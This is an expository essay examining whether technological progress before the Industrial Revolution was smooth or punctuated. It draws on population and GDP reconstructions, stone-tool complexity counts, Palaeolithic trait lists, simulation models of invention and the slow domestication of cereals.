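# Is technological progress steady or punctuated? The evidence from before the Industrial Revolution

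## Four shapes of progress, and how early progress is measured

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Over the last two centuries it has been fast enough to notice within a lifetime, and governments have collected statistics on it. Almost no such statistics exist for the time before the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, and scholars disagree about how progress unfolded over the long run. Some think it built up slowly and sped up smoothly as more people had more ideas to work with. Others think little changed for long stretches, which were broken by a few great transitions such as the move from foraging to farming.

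Hardly anyone disputes that people invented things before 1750. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, finds plenty of technological progress before then, including the printing press, but judges it too weak to have raised the very low growth rates of the time by much. The dispute is about pace, which matters because anyone who wants to say when another great transition might come has to choose a curve to describe the earlier ones.

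### Four curves

Suppose that A stands for the level of technology on some index. Linear (additive) progress adds the same absolute amount in each period:

A(t) = A₀ + bt

Here A₀ is the starting level and b is the yearly gain. The percentage growth rate is b divided by A, so it falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, g:

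A(t) = A₀(1 + g)ᵗ

Every doubling now takes equally long, about 70 years at 1 per cent a year. This length is the doubling time.

Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the level reached. The simplest version is

A(t) = C ÷ (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a finite date. The growth rate at any moment works out at 1 ÷ (T − t), which equals A ÷ C, so a doubling of the level also doubles the rate. Each doubling uses up half the time left before T, and at T the formula gives infinity. Since no real quantity gets there, a hyperbola can at best describe a stretch of history. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits one to gross world product, the value of everything produced in the world in a year, for AD 1 to 1973. The correlation is 0.998 and the end date is 1987, a year in which the world economy remained finite.

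Punctuated progress, which has no single formula, consists of long periods of little change separated by short periods of rapid change. People use "punctuated" for two different patterns. In the first, the level of output jumps when a new technique is introduced, and then little happens for a long time. In the second, the growth rate jumps, so an economy that used to double every five hundred years starts doubling every hundred and keeps doing so. All five columns in the table start at 100 and reach 800 in year 700.

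| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Punctuated: level jumps | Punctuated: growth rate jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 135 | 114 | 100 | 115 |
| 200 | 300 | 181 | 133 | 100 | 132 |
| 300 | 400 | 244 | 160 | 100 | 152 |
| 400 | 500 | 328 | 200 | 800 | 174 |
| 500 | 600 | 442 | 267 | 800 | 200 |
| 600 | 700 | 594 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 700 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
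| 800 | 900 | 1,077 | infinite | 800 | 1,600 |

The hyperbola doubles in 400 years, then in 200, then in 100. The last column has a single abrupt break in year 500, yet it stays within a point or two of the hyperbola for the first two centuries and meets it again in years 600 and 700. Somebody with five or six rough figures could not tell the two apart, but the forecasts for year 800 are very different. Much of the argument over the real record is likewise between shapes that rough data cannot distinguish.

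### Where the word "punctuated" comes from

The phrase "punctuated equilibrium" comes from palaeontology. Palaeontologists expected species to change slowly and evenly, so they treated every break in a fossil sequence as missing evidence. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould attacked this habit in *Punctuated Equilibria*. They proposed that a new species forms quickly, in a small population at the edge of its ancestor's range, and then changes little. The long period of stability is the equilibrium, and the rapid formation of new species punctuates it. Mokyr brought the phrase into economics in 1990 with an article titled *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress*.

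In the biological theory, a species returns to rest after its burst of change, which corresponds to a jump in level. An industrial economy that keeps growing faster than its predecessor has not returned to rest, so the borrowed phrase does not fit it well. The theory's explanation of sudden breaks applies better to technology. Eldredge and Gould argued that a sharp break in one column of rock usually marks the arrival of a species that had developed elsewhere. An archaeologist who finds a new toolkit appearing suddenly in one valley has to consider the same possibility. Eldredge and Gould also admitted their own bias, holding that the fossils alone could not decide between the gradual and the punctuated picture and that everyone comes to the evidence with one of them already in mind.

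### Measuring technology without statistics

The obvious way to measure progress in the earliest periods is by tools: how many kinds a group made, or how many parts and steps each one needed. Stone tools survive from millions of years ago, but wood, hide and fibre mostly rot, and knowledge of plants, seasons or healing may leave no object. One group's toolkit is also a poor guide to what humanity as a whole knew. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, an economics paper that describes progress as extremely slow over nearly all of the 200,000 years of anatomically modern humans, points out that many foraging societies kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world.

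Nearly all the very long charts of progress use population to measure technology. The reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who wrote around 1800. If a better plough raises the harvest, food per person goes up, more children survive, and the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less than the last, and income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The society ends up with more people, who are about as poor as people were before. In a Malthusian economy, the number of people a territory supports therefore shows how good its technology is. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) builds on this link and adds a second one, from more people to more inventions.

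Population is an imperfect proxy for technology because it also changes for other reasons. By Kremer's figures, the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. Nobody thinks the survivors lost a similar share of their knowledge. Inventions that don't increase the food supply, such as better clocks or telescopes, barely affect population. The link between technology and population fails altogether once incomes rise and families choose to have fewer children.

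Where account books survive, historians can instead use wages, rents and prices to estimate total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, land and capital. In a market economy, the payments to workers, landlords and owners of capital add up to the value of what they jointly produce. If wages, rents and returns to capital all rise faster than prices, the same inputs must be producing more. The estimate has to include every kind of payment. In a farming economy where two thirds of output goes to labour and one third to land, leaving capital aside, a plague might make workers scarce, so that real wages rise 10 per cent and real rents fall 20 per cent. The weighted changes cancel (⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0), so productivity has not changed, but a historian with only wage data would conclude that it had risen.

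The method needs long runs of prices and functioning markets, so it works only for a few places and the last several centuries. It also picks up changes other than technology. In *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, Mokyr (2003) reports that economic historians have come to credit many early episodes of growth more to better institutions and trade, which let people specialise in what they did best, than to new techniques.

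### How the long world series were built

Kremer's table of world population has 38 figures, from one million BC to 1990. Those before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Only ten of the figures are for dates before 200 BC, although that period covers all but the last 2,200 years of the million. These ten rest on archaeological and anthropological evidence. Roman and Chinese censuses begin to help only after 200 BC.

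The clearest example of such evidence is McEvedy and Jones's figure for *Homo erectus*, the early human species that spread from Africa across southern Asia and Europe. They start from the gorilla, which lives at about one animal per square kilometre. Because *Homo erectus* ate a good deal of meat, and meat-eaters live at much lower densities than plant-eaters, they cut this to one person per ten square kilometres, which is roughly consistent with the density of modern foragers in Australia. They put the species' range at 68 million square kilometres and suppose a quarter of it was habitable, which gives 1.7 million people. Deevey's figure for a million years ago is 125,000. Biraben (2003), in INED's *The Rising Numbers of Humankind*, uses much the same method and gets between 500,000 and 700,000.

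McEvedy and Jones then leave the density unchanged when *Homo sapiens* takes over. Their total climbs to 4 million by 10,000 BC almost entirely because people had moved into the north, the Americas and Australia. The long calm before farming is therefore partly a result of their assumption. If a better spear had let twice as many people live on the same plain, their method could not have detected it. They write that their answers are usually "fairly certain within an order of magnitude", and joke that they have "not often" pulled figures out of the sky.

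Other scholars' estimates of world population agree only loosely. A U.S. Census Bureau compilation lists estimates from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1. For 2000 BC, Biraben puts the total at up to 100 million, nearly four times McEvedy and Jones's 27 million. Even where estimates agree, the agreement is weak evidence. *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002) traces the consensus on world population after 1650 largely to one man, Walter Willcox, who had a particular interest in showing that European expansion had made world population grow.

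Estimating world product from population requires a figure for income per person, which is missing for most of history. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person from 1820 onwards. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, richer decades had faster population growth. Each additional percentage point of annual growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier times and used population growth to estimate income per person back to one million BC. The world product figures before 1820 in this series are therefore calculated from population and population growth, with no independent observations of income.

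De Long also adjusted for new goods. He estimated that about three quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in income per person since then by an additional factor of four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary. Income per person rises about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000 in the adjusted series and about eightfold in the unadjusted one. The adjustment alone makes the break at the Industrial Revolution much sharper.

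Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 incomes did not change in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.2 per cent a year in western Europe. His estimates for earlier times rest mostly on a round figure for bare subsistence, $400 a head. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gets his first data point, a world product of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, by multiplying that $400 by McEvedy and Jones's population estimate of 4 million. Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for every population estimate before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a data note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Because of such shared sources, fitting one curve to Kremer's, De Long's and Roodman's data is closer to one test than three.

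Even so, the figures give a fairly secure average pace of growth over very long spans. Kremer points out that a large proportional error in a tiny growth rate is still small in absolute terms. In his table, population grows from 1 million to 3.34 million between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, or 0.0004 per cent a year. If the later figure were ten times too low, growth would still have averaged only about 0.0013 per cent, against nearly 2 per cent in the 1960s. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, finds that growth rates in De Long's series range over five orders of magnitude, which rules out a single exponential under any plausible correction. But the path within each span remains uncertain, and the dispute between a smooth curve and a series of jumps is about that path.

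### The effect of scale

Farming began in the Middle East between 10,000 and 8000 BC by Biraben's dates, appeared on the Yellow River from 8000 BC, and took until 4000 BC to spread across Europe. McEvedy and Jones place the start of sub-Saharan Africa's own farming expansion in the first centuries AD, when the Eurasian one was running out. The spread of farming therefore took roughly ten thousand years, but it looks sudden on a chart twenty centimetres wide that covers a million years, because it occupies only two millimetres.

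Other axes give the opposite impression. Roodman plots world product since 10,000 BC on ordinary axes and gets a hockey stick. He then plots the same numbers with each tenfold rise in product taking up the same height. He scales time in the same way, counting back from 2047, so the span from 10 to 100 years before that date is as wide as the span from 100 to 1,000 years before it. The points now fall close to a straight line, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions are "gentle ripples".

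Wide gaps between data points also smooth a record. Biraben warns that population totals at long intervals make growth look falsely steady, and that the regularity disappears when the points are closer together. China has the best series of early censuses, which show that an epidemic in AD 70, possibly smallpox, cut the population by 30 per cent within a few years. Biraben thinks it is reasonable to assume that the disease did the same elsewhere. Kremer's table gives a world population of 170 million in AD 1 and 190 million in AD 200, with no figure in between.

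## Stone tools over 3.3 million years

Stone tools are more direct evidence of early technology than population totals. They survive from about 3.3 million years ago onwards. Each one keeps the scars of the blows that shaped it, so archaeologists can work out how it was made.

### Counting the steps in a tool

Toolmakers get a sharp edge by knapping, which means hitting a lump of stone (the core) with a hammer to remove a flake. Over three million years they also learned to turn the core between blows, prepare the edge where the hammer would land, trim the flake afterwards, and use softer hammers for finer work. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, treated each such action as one procedural unit, or step, and counted the steps needed to make tools from the whole period. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology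 traced back* puts the sample at 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites.

*The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022) describes the counting in detail for an earlier set of 56 sequences. Paige read the published description of each site and marked each of 33 possible steps as present or absent, following a codebook that specified the evidence required. The oldest tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, score two, for a stone hammer and a stone anvil. Flakes from Gona in Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, score three, because their makers used a hammer, held the core in the hand and turned it. The highest score is 19, for blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. Their makers shaped the front and back of the core, struck it from several sides to keep its curve, and probably combined four ways of detaching a blade, including a punch and direct pressure.

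To find when cumulative culture began, Paige and Perreault needed to know how many steps a toolmaker could manage without it. Cumulative culture is know-how built up over generations beyond what one person could invent, so they collected cases of toolmaking that do not depend on it. Chimpanzees at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. In the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees fish for termites with a plant stem that they strip, clip to length, split, fray and bite into separate fibres. When the brush wears out, they pull it through a closed fist. Paige counts six steps. In an experiment that Moore and Perston published in 2016, a knapper chose each striking point at random, with no finished tool in mind, and some of the cores looked like products of a planned five-step method. These cases and the work of first-time knappers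 give a baseline of one to six steps. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) also supports a low baseline. It argues that people can work out how to make the simple cores and flakes of the Oldowan, which appear about 2.6 million years ago, without copying anybody.

According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), sequences older than 1.8 million years stay within the baseline. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives them 2 to 4 steps. Sequences from between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago have 4 to 7 steps, so they overlap the baseline and slightly exceed it. Later sequences have 5 to 18. (The Finnish blades have one step more than the university's upper figure, which doesn't affect the argument.) Nearly all the growth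 was at the top of the range, since people went on making five-step tools when these were good enough.

The date of 600,000 years depends on how strict the comparison is. In the dissertation, Paige put the threshold at about 1.8 million years ago, when a sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda has seven steps, one more than the termite brush. Paige and Perreault later looked for the point when stone tools became significantly more complex than the baseline, and dated it to 600,000 years ago. Even the later date is before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neanderthal sequences have 9 to 13 steps, and those of modern humans before 12,000 years ago have 7 to 15.

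Step counts are also a rough guide to skill. The handaxes from Boxgrove in England, about 500,000 years old, score nine, yet a modern learner probably needs over a hundred hours of practice, with spoken teaching, to master making them. A count gives hard and easy steps equal weight and leaves out how the steps fit together. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) examined how actions are nested inside other actions. Chimpanzees' sequences had the least nesting, and those of the Acheulean, the handaxe tradition that began about 1.7 million years ago, had more than those of the Oldowan. By that measure, toolmaking had already advanced during the long middle period in which step counts barely exceed a chimpanzee's.

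### A longer list of inventions

Stone is only part of what people made. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, listed 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age. They range from stone-knapping methods and glue to beads, burials, poison and seafaring. Each trait has a date for its first consolidated appearance, the time from which it turns up consistently; isolated and disputed early finds do not count. The two scholars divide the 3.3 million years into nine periods, which contain these numbers of new traits:

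| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 2.8 million | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 million to 2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 50,000 to the present | 27 | 54 |

The first seven traits are all dated to the start of the list, so they are a starting stock. For the next 2.2 million years, a new trait appears about once every 200,000 years, and after that the pace rises roughly a hundredfold. Half of the traits date from the last 100,000 years, which is 3 per cent of the period.

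The ninth trait on the list dates from 2.4 million years ago, the eighteenth from 780,000, the thirty-sixth from 320,000 and the seventy-second from 65,000. The total therefore took about 1.6 million years to double, then 460,000, then 255,000. In this rough comparison, the shrinking doubling times do not fit a single exponential, which has a constant doubling time, but they fit either a hyperbola or a few upward jumps in the growth rate.

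The list exaggerates the rise and its bumps for two reasons. First, specialists divide some kinds of material more finely than others. The Acheulean, which lasted over a million years, is a single entry, while paintings, engravings and carvings fill eleven, with separate entries for one colour and for several. Second, dates are rounded. Nine of the eleven traits in the period from 400,000 to 300,000 years ago are dated to exactly 400,000, though nobody supposes that they arrived together. They include three versions of the Levallois method (shaping a core in advance so that one blow yields a flake of the intended form), two ways of making fire, and wooden handles. When Colagè and d'Errico tested their periods by moving the boundaries 20 per cent towards the present, only 61 per cent of the traits stayed in the same period.

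They wanted to know how people passed these skills on. With advice from specialists, they scored 19 ways of learning for each trait, from watching at a distance to hearing an explanation with no demonstration. Demonstration for the learner's benefit dominates from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, and demonstration with explanation dominates by about 300,000 years ago. Learning in separate modules, which a person can later combine in different ways, becomes dominant only after 75,000 years ago. They found "no abrupt change" at any point and regard this as incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced the modern mind. Gradual change in teaching could still have gone along with jumps in what people made. The scores are also informed judgements about the least that each skill would have required.

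### The "human revolution"

The idea of a single biological change comes from an older dispute. Many archaeologists used to think that modern human behaviour appeared quite suddenly, 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Nautilus' *The modern mind may be 100,000 years old* traces this view to a focus on Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived around 40,000 years ago and new tools, jewellery, cave art and ivory figurines followed in quick succession. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed this sudden change to a new mental capacity.

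In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks answered with *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that the supposed signs of the revolution, such as blades, bone tools, pigment and long-distance exchange, appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at scattered sites and at different times. People developed them gradually in Africa and later carried them elsewhere. On this reading, the European record has a sharp break because these practices arrived already developed, like the new species in Eldredge and Gould's columns of rock. Wadley (2021), in *What Stimulated Rapid, Cumulative Innovation After 100,000 Years Ago?*, likewise describes a visible build-up of innovations after that date rather than a revolution, and suggests that technology, thought and social life drove one another.

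The dates that Colagè and d'Errico collected fit a long build-up with a fast last stage. Twenty of the traits, including bone awls, perforated beads and bows and arrows, date from between 80,000 and 64,000 years ago. Many of the traits are therefore older than the supposed revolution, and McBrearty and Brooks were right about the long preparation. But another 19 date from between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, and only eight are younger. Seven of the 19 are kinds of painting, engraving or carving, which specialists have divided finely.

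### What time has destroyed

Old sites are scarcer than young ones because floods, erosion and decay have had longer to destroy them. In 2009 the archaeologist Todd Surovell and colleagues proposed a way to correct for this. Volcanoes have presumably erupted at a fairly steady rate, so if dated volcanic deposits get rarer with age, the decline measures the destruction. Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, give a later version of the curve:

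n = 8589.83 × (t + 1020.62)^(−1.198)

Here n is the relative number of surviving deposits that are t years old. By this formula, 2.3 times as many deposits survive from 40,000 years ago as from 80,000, so an archaeologist comparing the two dates should multiply the older count by 2.3. Radiocarbon dating works only for about the last 50,000 years, so applying the formula to anything older is extrapolation. It implies that about 35 times as many deposits survive from 50,000 years ago as from a million. Loss on that scale could explain a good part of the hundredfold rise in new traits but hardly all of it, because a trait is listed even if only one site with it survives.

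Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, applied such a correction to the human revolution. The corrected figures still peak at 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, without the gradual increase beforehand that should appear if losses alone had created the sudden rise in symbolic objects. Kelly and colleagues add that research bias may explain much of the peak, because archaeologists have not searched all places and periods equally.

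A correction of this kind multiplies the number of finds, so it cannot account for kinds of object that archaeologists have never found. The earliest wooden spears date from around 500,000 years ago and come from places such as Clacton in England and Schöningen in Germany, where waterlogged ground kept out the air. Paige notes that deposits like these probably do not exist for the same period in Africa, so nobody can tell whether people there made spears earlier. If they did, the invention appears too late in the record, in the period of faster change. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi made the same point to Scientific American about wooden structures, ropes and nets, any of which might be older than 600,000 years. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2024) examined the belongings of living African foragers and found that even these groups would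 leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour, though nobody doubts they are capable of it.

Colagè and d'Errico scored each trait on how well it survives and how easily archaeologists recognise it, to test whether these differences affect when traits first appear in the record. The scores explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the dates of first appearance. This suggests that the differences did little to distort the order of the traits on the list, but the test cannot include traits that left no trace.

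Paige's own checks on the stone tools show that the timing of any change in pace is uncertain. For each stretch of 100,000 years, Paige recorded how far the longest known sequence had grown, then estimated when the pace changed, assuming that it changed exactly once. Using the raw data, Paige estimated with 90 per cent probability that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. Allowing for errors in dating and counting extended the range back to 2.7 million years ago. Only 12 of the 56 sequences are older than 770,000 years, and the longest of 44 sequences will tend to be longer than the longest of 12 even if nothing has changed. When Paige thinned out the younger sequences to match, the range covered nearly the whole record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present, though the best-supported dates still fell within the last million years.

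Uneven sampling distorts medians much less than maximums. The median sequence has five steps before 800,000 years ago and ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago. This is better evidence for a real rise than any record-breaking tool, but it does not show whether the rise was sudden.

The variety of tools has a flatter history. Paige checked 1,195 collections for 21 techniques and types of tool. The most found in one collection is 17, at Twin Rivers in Zambia around 200,000 years ago, and no later collection has more. A search for a change of pace in these data gave a range from 3.5 million years ago to the present, so it identified no particular date. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no early gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the craft and reinvented it.

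*Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) argued that no existing dataset was adequate for testing whether technology grows more complex, partly because nobody could show that the chosen examples were representative. Later studies use much larger samples, but they still rely on what survived and what excavators chose to describe.

### Longer gaps make change look slower

Even a perfectly preserved record would mislead if the observations were further apart in the distant past. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change from archaeological reports, such as how quickly stone points grew longer or the walls of pots grew thinner. The unit is the darwin, a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ that lie Δt million years apart,

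rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| ÷ Δt

If potters make their pots 10 per cent thicker over one century and their successors undo the change over the next, an archaeologist with pots from the start, middle and end of the period will measure a rate of 953 darwins for each century. With only the first and last pots, the measured rate would be zero. Real traditions reverse often enough for this effect to show up across the whole sample. In the line that Perreault fitted, the typical rate is 21,989 darwins when measurements are a year apart and 349 when they are a thousand years apart. Each tenfold increase in the gap cuts the measured rate to about a quarter.

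Older finds are usually separated by longer intervals, so the distant past would look slower even if people had always changed their tools at the same speed. Perreault concludes that this at least partly explains why recent periods seem faster. The rates in the sample measure changes in size, which can reverse and cancel out. Trait counts avoid this problem because a list of first appearances can only grow, but averaging them over a long period still hides bursts of change. For example, five of the seven traits that first appeared between 2 million and 600,000 years ago date from between 1 million and 780,000 years ago. That is 2.3 traits per 100,000 years, more than four times the average for the whole period.

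### A simulation with a constant chance of invention

If the bursts are at least partly real, they could have a cause outside technology, such as a better brain or a change of climate, or they could come from invention itself. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) uses a computer model to test whether invention alone could produce bursts. The model has a population of fixed size, N, and runs in time steps that can stand for generations.

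New tools begin with lucky leaps, which are inventions that owe nothing to existing tools. In each step every person has the same small chance, P, of making one. With 100 people and a chance of 0.002 each, a leap comes along every five steps on average:

expected leaps after t steps = P × N × t = 0.2t

This is linear progress, but its timing is irregular because chance does not space events evenly. About one leap in twenty is followed by a wait of fifteen steps or more, three times the average.

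A leap makes related tools worth inventing. Once somebody has a fishing net, a weight to sink it becomes useful, and a similar net may catch animals on land. In the model, each leap makes between 1 and 20 of these toolkit inventions possible, or 10.5 on average, and people find them much faster than they make leaps. Each leap therefore adds about 11.5 tools, including the leap itself. On average, growth is still linear, at 2.3 tools per step, but in any single run the number of tools rises quickly after each leap and then stays nearly flat until the next, even though neither the people nor their surroundings change.

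A new leap can also combine with tools that people already have. If leaps combine only with other leaps and one combination in five is useful, the number of useful combinations grows with the square of time, as ½ × (P × N)² × 0.2 × t², because each new leap has more earlier leaps to combine with. The table shows the averages if people find every possible tool immediately and lose none.

| Steps | Leaps | Toolkit inventions | Useful combinations | Total |
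|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 210 | 40 | 270 |
| 500 | 100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 2,150 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 6,300 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 4,200 | 16,000 | 20,600 |

If a leap can also combine with earlier combinations, growth becomes exponential. Each leap adds about a fifth to the stock of tools that can be combined, so the stock doubles after about four leaps. Kolodny and colleagues also tried a version in which some combinations act as new leaps. With certain settings, the stock grew faster than exponentially, and in some runs growth that began in steps became smooth as the number of tools rose.

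The shape of the curve depends on how quickly people follow a leap with toolkit inventions and combinations. When these come quickly, the curve has sharp jumps. When they come almost as slowly as the leaps themselves, they are still accumulating when the next leap arrives, and the curve looks smooth or even nearly straight. The length of the simulation also matters, because a curve with obvious jumps over 500 time steps can look smooth over 40,000.

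### Losses and limits

People forget tools as well as invent them. In the model, each tool has a small chance of disappearing at every step, and the chance is lower when more people know the tool. Net weights are useless without nets, so a population that forgets how to make nets also loses net weights. Losing one leap means losing its whole toolkit and its combinations, so most losses are tiny but a few eliminate many tools at once. This is one way to explain cases such as the loss of skills in Tasmania without an outside disaster.

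Losses also set a limit. If q is the basic chance of loss, a tool that all N people know disappears with probability q ÷ N per step. The number of leaps in use, n, stops growing when gains equal losses:

P × N = n × q ÷ N, which gives n = N² × P ÷ q

A population twice as large supports four times as many leaps, because it has twice as many inventors and each tool is half as likely to vanish. A tool's chance of vanishing depends on how many people know it. In a population of 100 where a tenth know every tool and the rest know half of them, the number of tools settles at the level that fewer than 75 people would sustain if they shared all they knew.

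People can also lose tools when their environment changes. Each tool is useful in the environment where people invented it and perhaps in others, and people soon drop those that stop being useful. The largest losses follow rare changes, because a population that has lived in one environment for a long time has accumulated specialised tools, whereas frequent changes leave a population with tools that work nearly anywhere.

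Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, extended the model with inventions that alter the conditions of invention. A better way of getting food raises the population by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.6. Something like writing lowers the rate of loss to between 0.5 and 0.9 of its former value. Either change raises the number of leaps that the group can keep. A 1.4-fold rise in population nearly doubles that number and also makes leaps more frequent. The stock climbs quickly to the new level and stays there, with small steps from individual leaps. The result looks much like the archaeological picture of long eras with minor changes inside them. If such inventions come close together, the population has no time to settle, and the plateaus disappear.

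### Which explanation fits the record

In the 2015 model, the chance that a given person makes a leap never changes, yet the output can still grow in steps, in a straight line on average, or exponentially. A burst in the record is therefore not evidence by itself for or against a sudden change in brains or climate. The new mental capacity Klein proposes would increase P in the model, and the stock would again climb quickly to a higher level.

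Nobody has fitted the model to the Palaeolithic. If each step is a generation of 25 years, the model's standard settings produce a leap every 125 years. For most of the time before 600,000 years ago, the record has one listed trait every 200,000 years. The settings would have to be very different to match this record, even if only a small share of leaps were important enough to be listed. The simulations show what a constant process could do, but not whether such a process occurred.

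The explanations make some different predictions. Kolodny and colleagues point out that chance forgetting should cause the greatest losses in small populations, while a change of environment should cause large losses in populations of every size. If a burst consists of tools derived from one major invention, the tools should be related and should appear after that invention. If a burst comes from an invention that raised the limit on population size, the population and the number of unrelated tools should have grown at the same time.

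Testing any of this requires dates precise enough to put inventions in order, but for most of the period the uncertainties run to tens of thousands of years. It also requires population estimates that do not come from the tools themselves, and these hardly exist before farming. Kolodny and colleagues add that a patchy record can make gradual change look punctuated. The evidence is still good enough to reject linear progress over the whole 3.3 million years, because the step counts and the list of traits both rise much faster towards the end, and known losses do not seem large enough to account for this. But it is too coarse to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few jumps, or to identify the cause of any jump.

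## The change from foraging to farming

The most famous burst in the record begins towards the end of the last Ice Age, and archaeologists can date finds from that time far more closely than earlier ones. *Homo sapiens* had by then lived by hunting and gathering for about 190,000 years. After the climate warmed, about 11,600 years ago, people on several continents began to plant crops and herd animals, and within a few thousand more years some of them had cities, metal and writing.

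The growth rate of world population also appears to have jumped. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, finds that three constant growth rates fit Deevey's series closely: 0.0004 per cent a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05 per cent until 300 years ago, and 0.7 per cent since. A population takes 173,000 years to double at 0.0004 per cent and about 1,400 years at 0.05 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson treats farming as a separate growth era, in which world output doubled roughly every 900 years.

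The figures for the periods before and after this jump are both weak. Deevey assumed that people steadily occupied more land and lived on it more densely, so these assumptions produce part of the acceleration. Deevey later described the work as "not very professional". *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review of the evidence for accelerating growth, traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

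The long-run average rate of population growth is safer to rely on. If the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, it grew by an average of 0.037 per cent a year, and even the most extreme pairings of published estimates give rates between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent. Evidence from plants and from the histories of single regions is a better guide to what happened within that period.

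### From wild to domesticated crops

The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe, so the seeds fall and sow themselves. Mutant plants whose ears don't shatter reproduce poorly in the wild. But people harvesting with sickles collect a larger share of the mutants' grain, because some of the wild type's grain falls to the ground as they cut. If they keep sowing part of the harvest, the mutants become more common, until the crop depends on people to reproduce.

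Cereals took thousands of years to lose shattering, the natural scattering of their ripe seeds. In simulations that *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* cites, sickle harvesting completes this change within two centuries, but in rice it actually took almost five thousand years. For wheat and barley in southwest Asia, *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BC, and *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives at least two or three thousand. Loss of shattering was one of the quicker changes. Research that Nature Middle East (2014) summarises found that larger seeds evolved more slowly.

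Early growers probably slowed domestication in several ways. Non-shattering plants are most common in the last harvest of the season, which growers may not have kept for seed. They may also have sown the same plots every year and planted close to wild stands. Wild food was plentiful, so they had little reason to farm more intensively.

Some specialists dispute the slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the proportions of shattering and non-shattering remains too simply. People were gathering wild wheat, barley and oats at Ohalo II in Israel 23,000 years ago, and villagers with a fully domesticated crop could have kept gathering wild cereals too. Their rubbish would then look like that of people with a half-domesticated crop. *Human-Plant Coevolution* describes an older school that also expected a rapid change, because it supposed that people deliberately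 chose the better plants.

Foraging and cultivation coexisted for long periods in several parts of the world, as shown by cases that Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) collected in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* People in Mexico grew squash some 4,000 years before domesticated maize and beans began to support a full farming economy. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and made huge quantities of pottery by 11,000 years ago, yet their first unambiguous domesticated plants are less than 3,000 years old. Maize reached eastern North America about 2,000 years ago and stayed a minor crop for nine centuries, then suddenly crowded out several local crops. The peoples of California and Australia did not take up farming until Europeans arrived.

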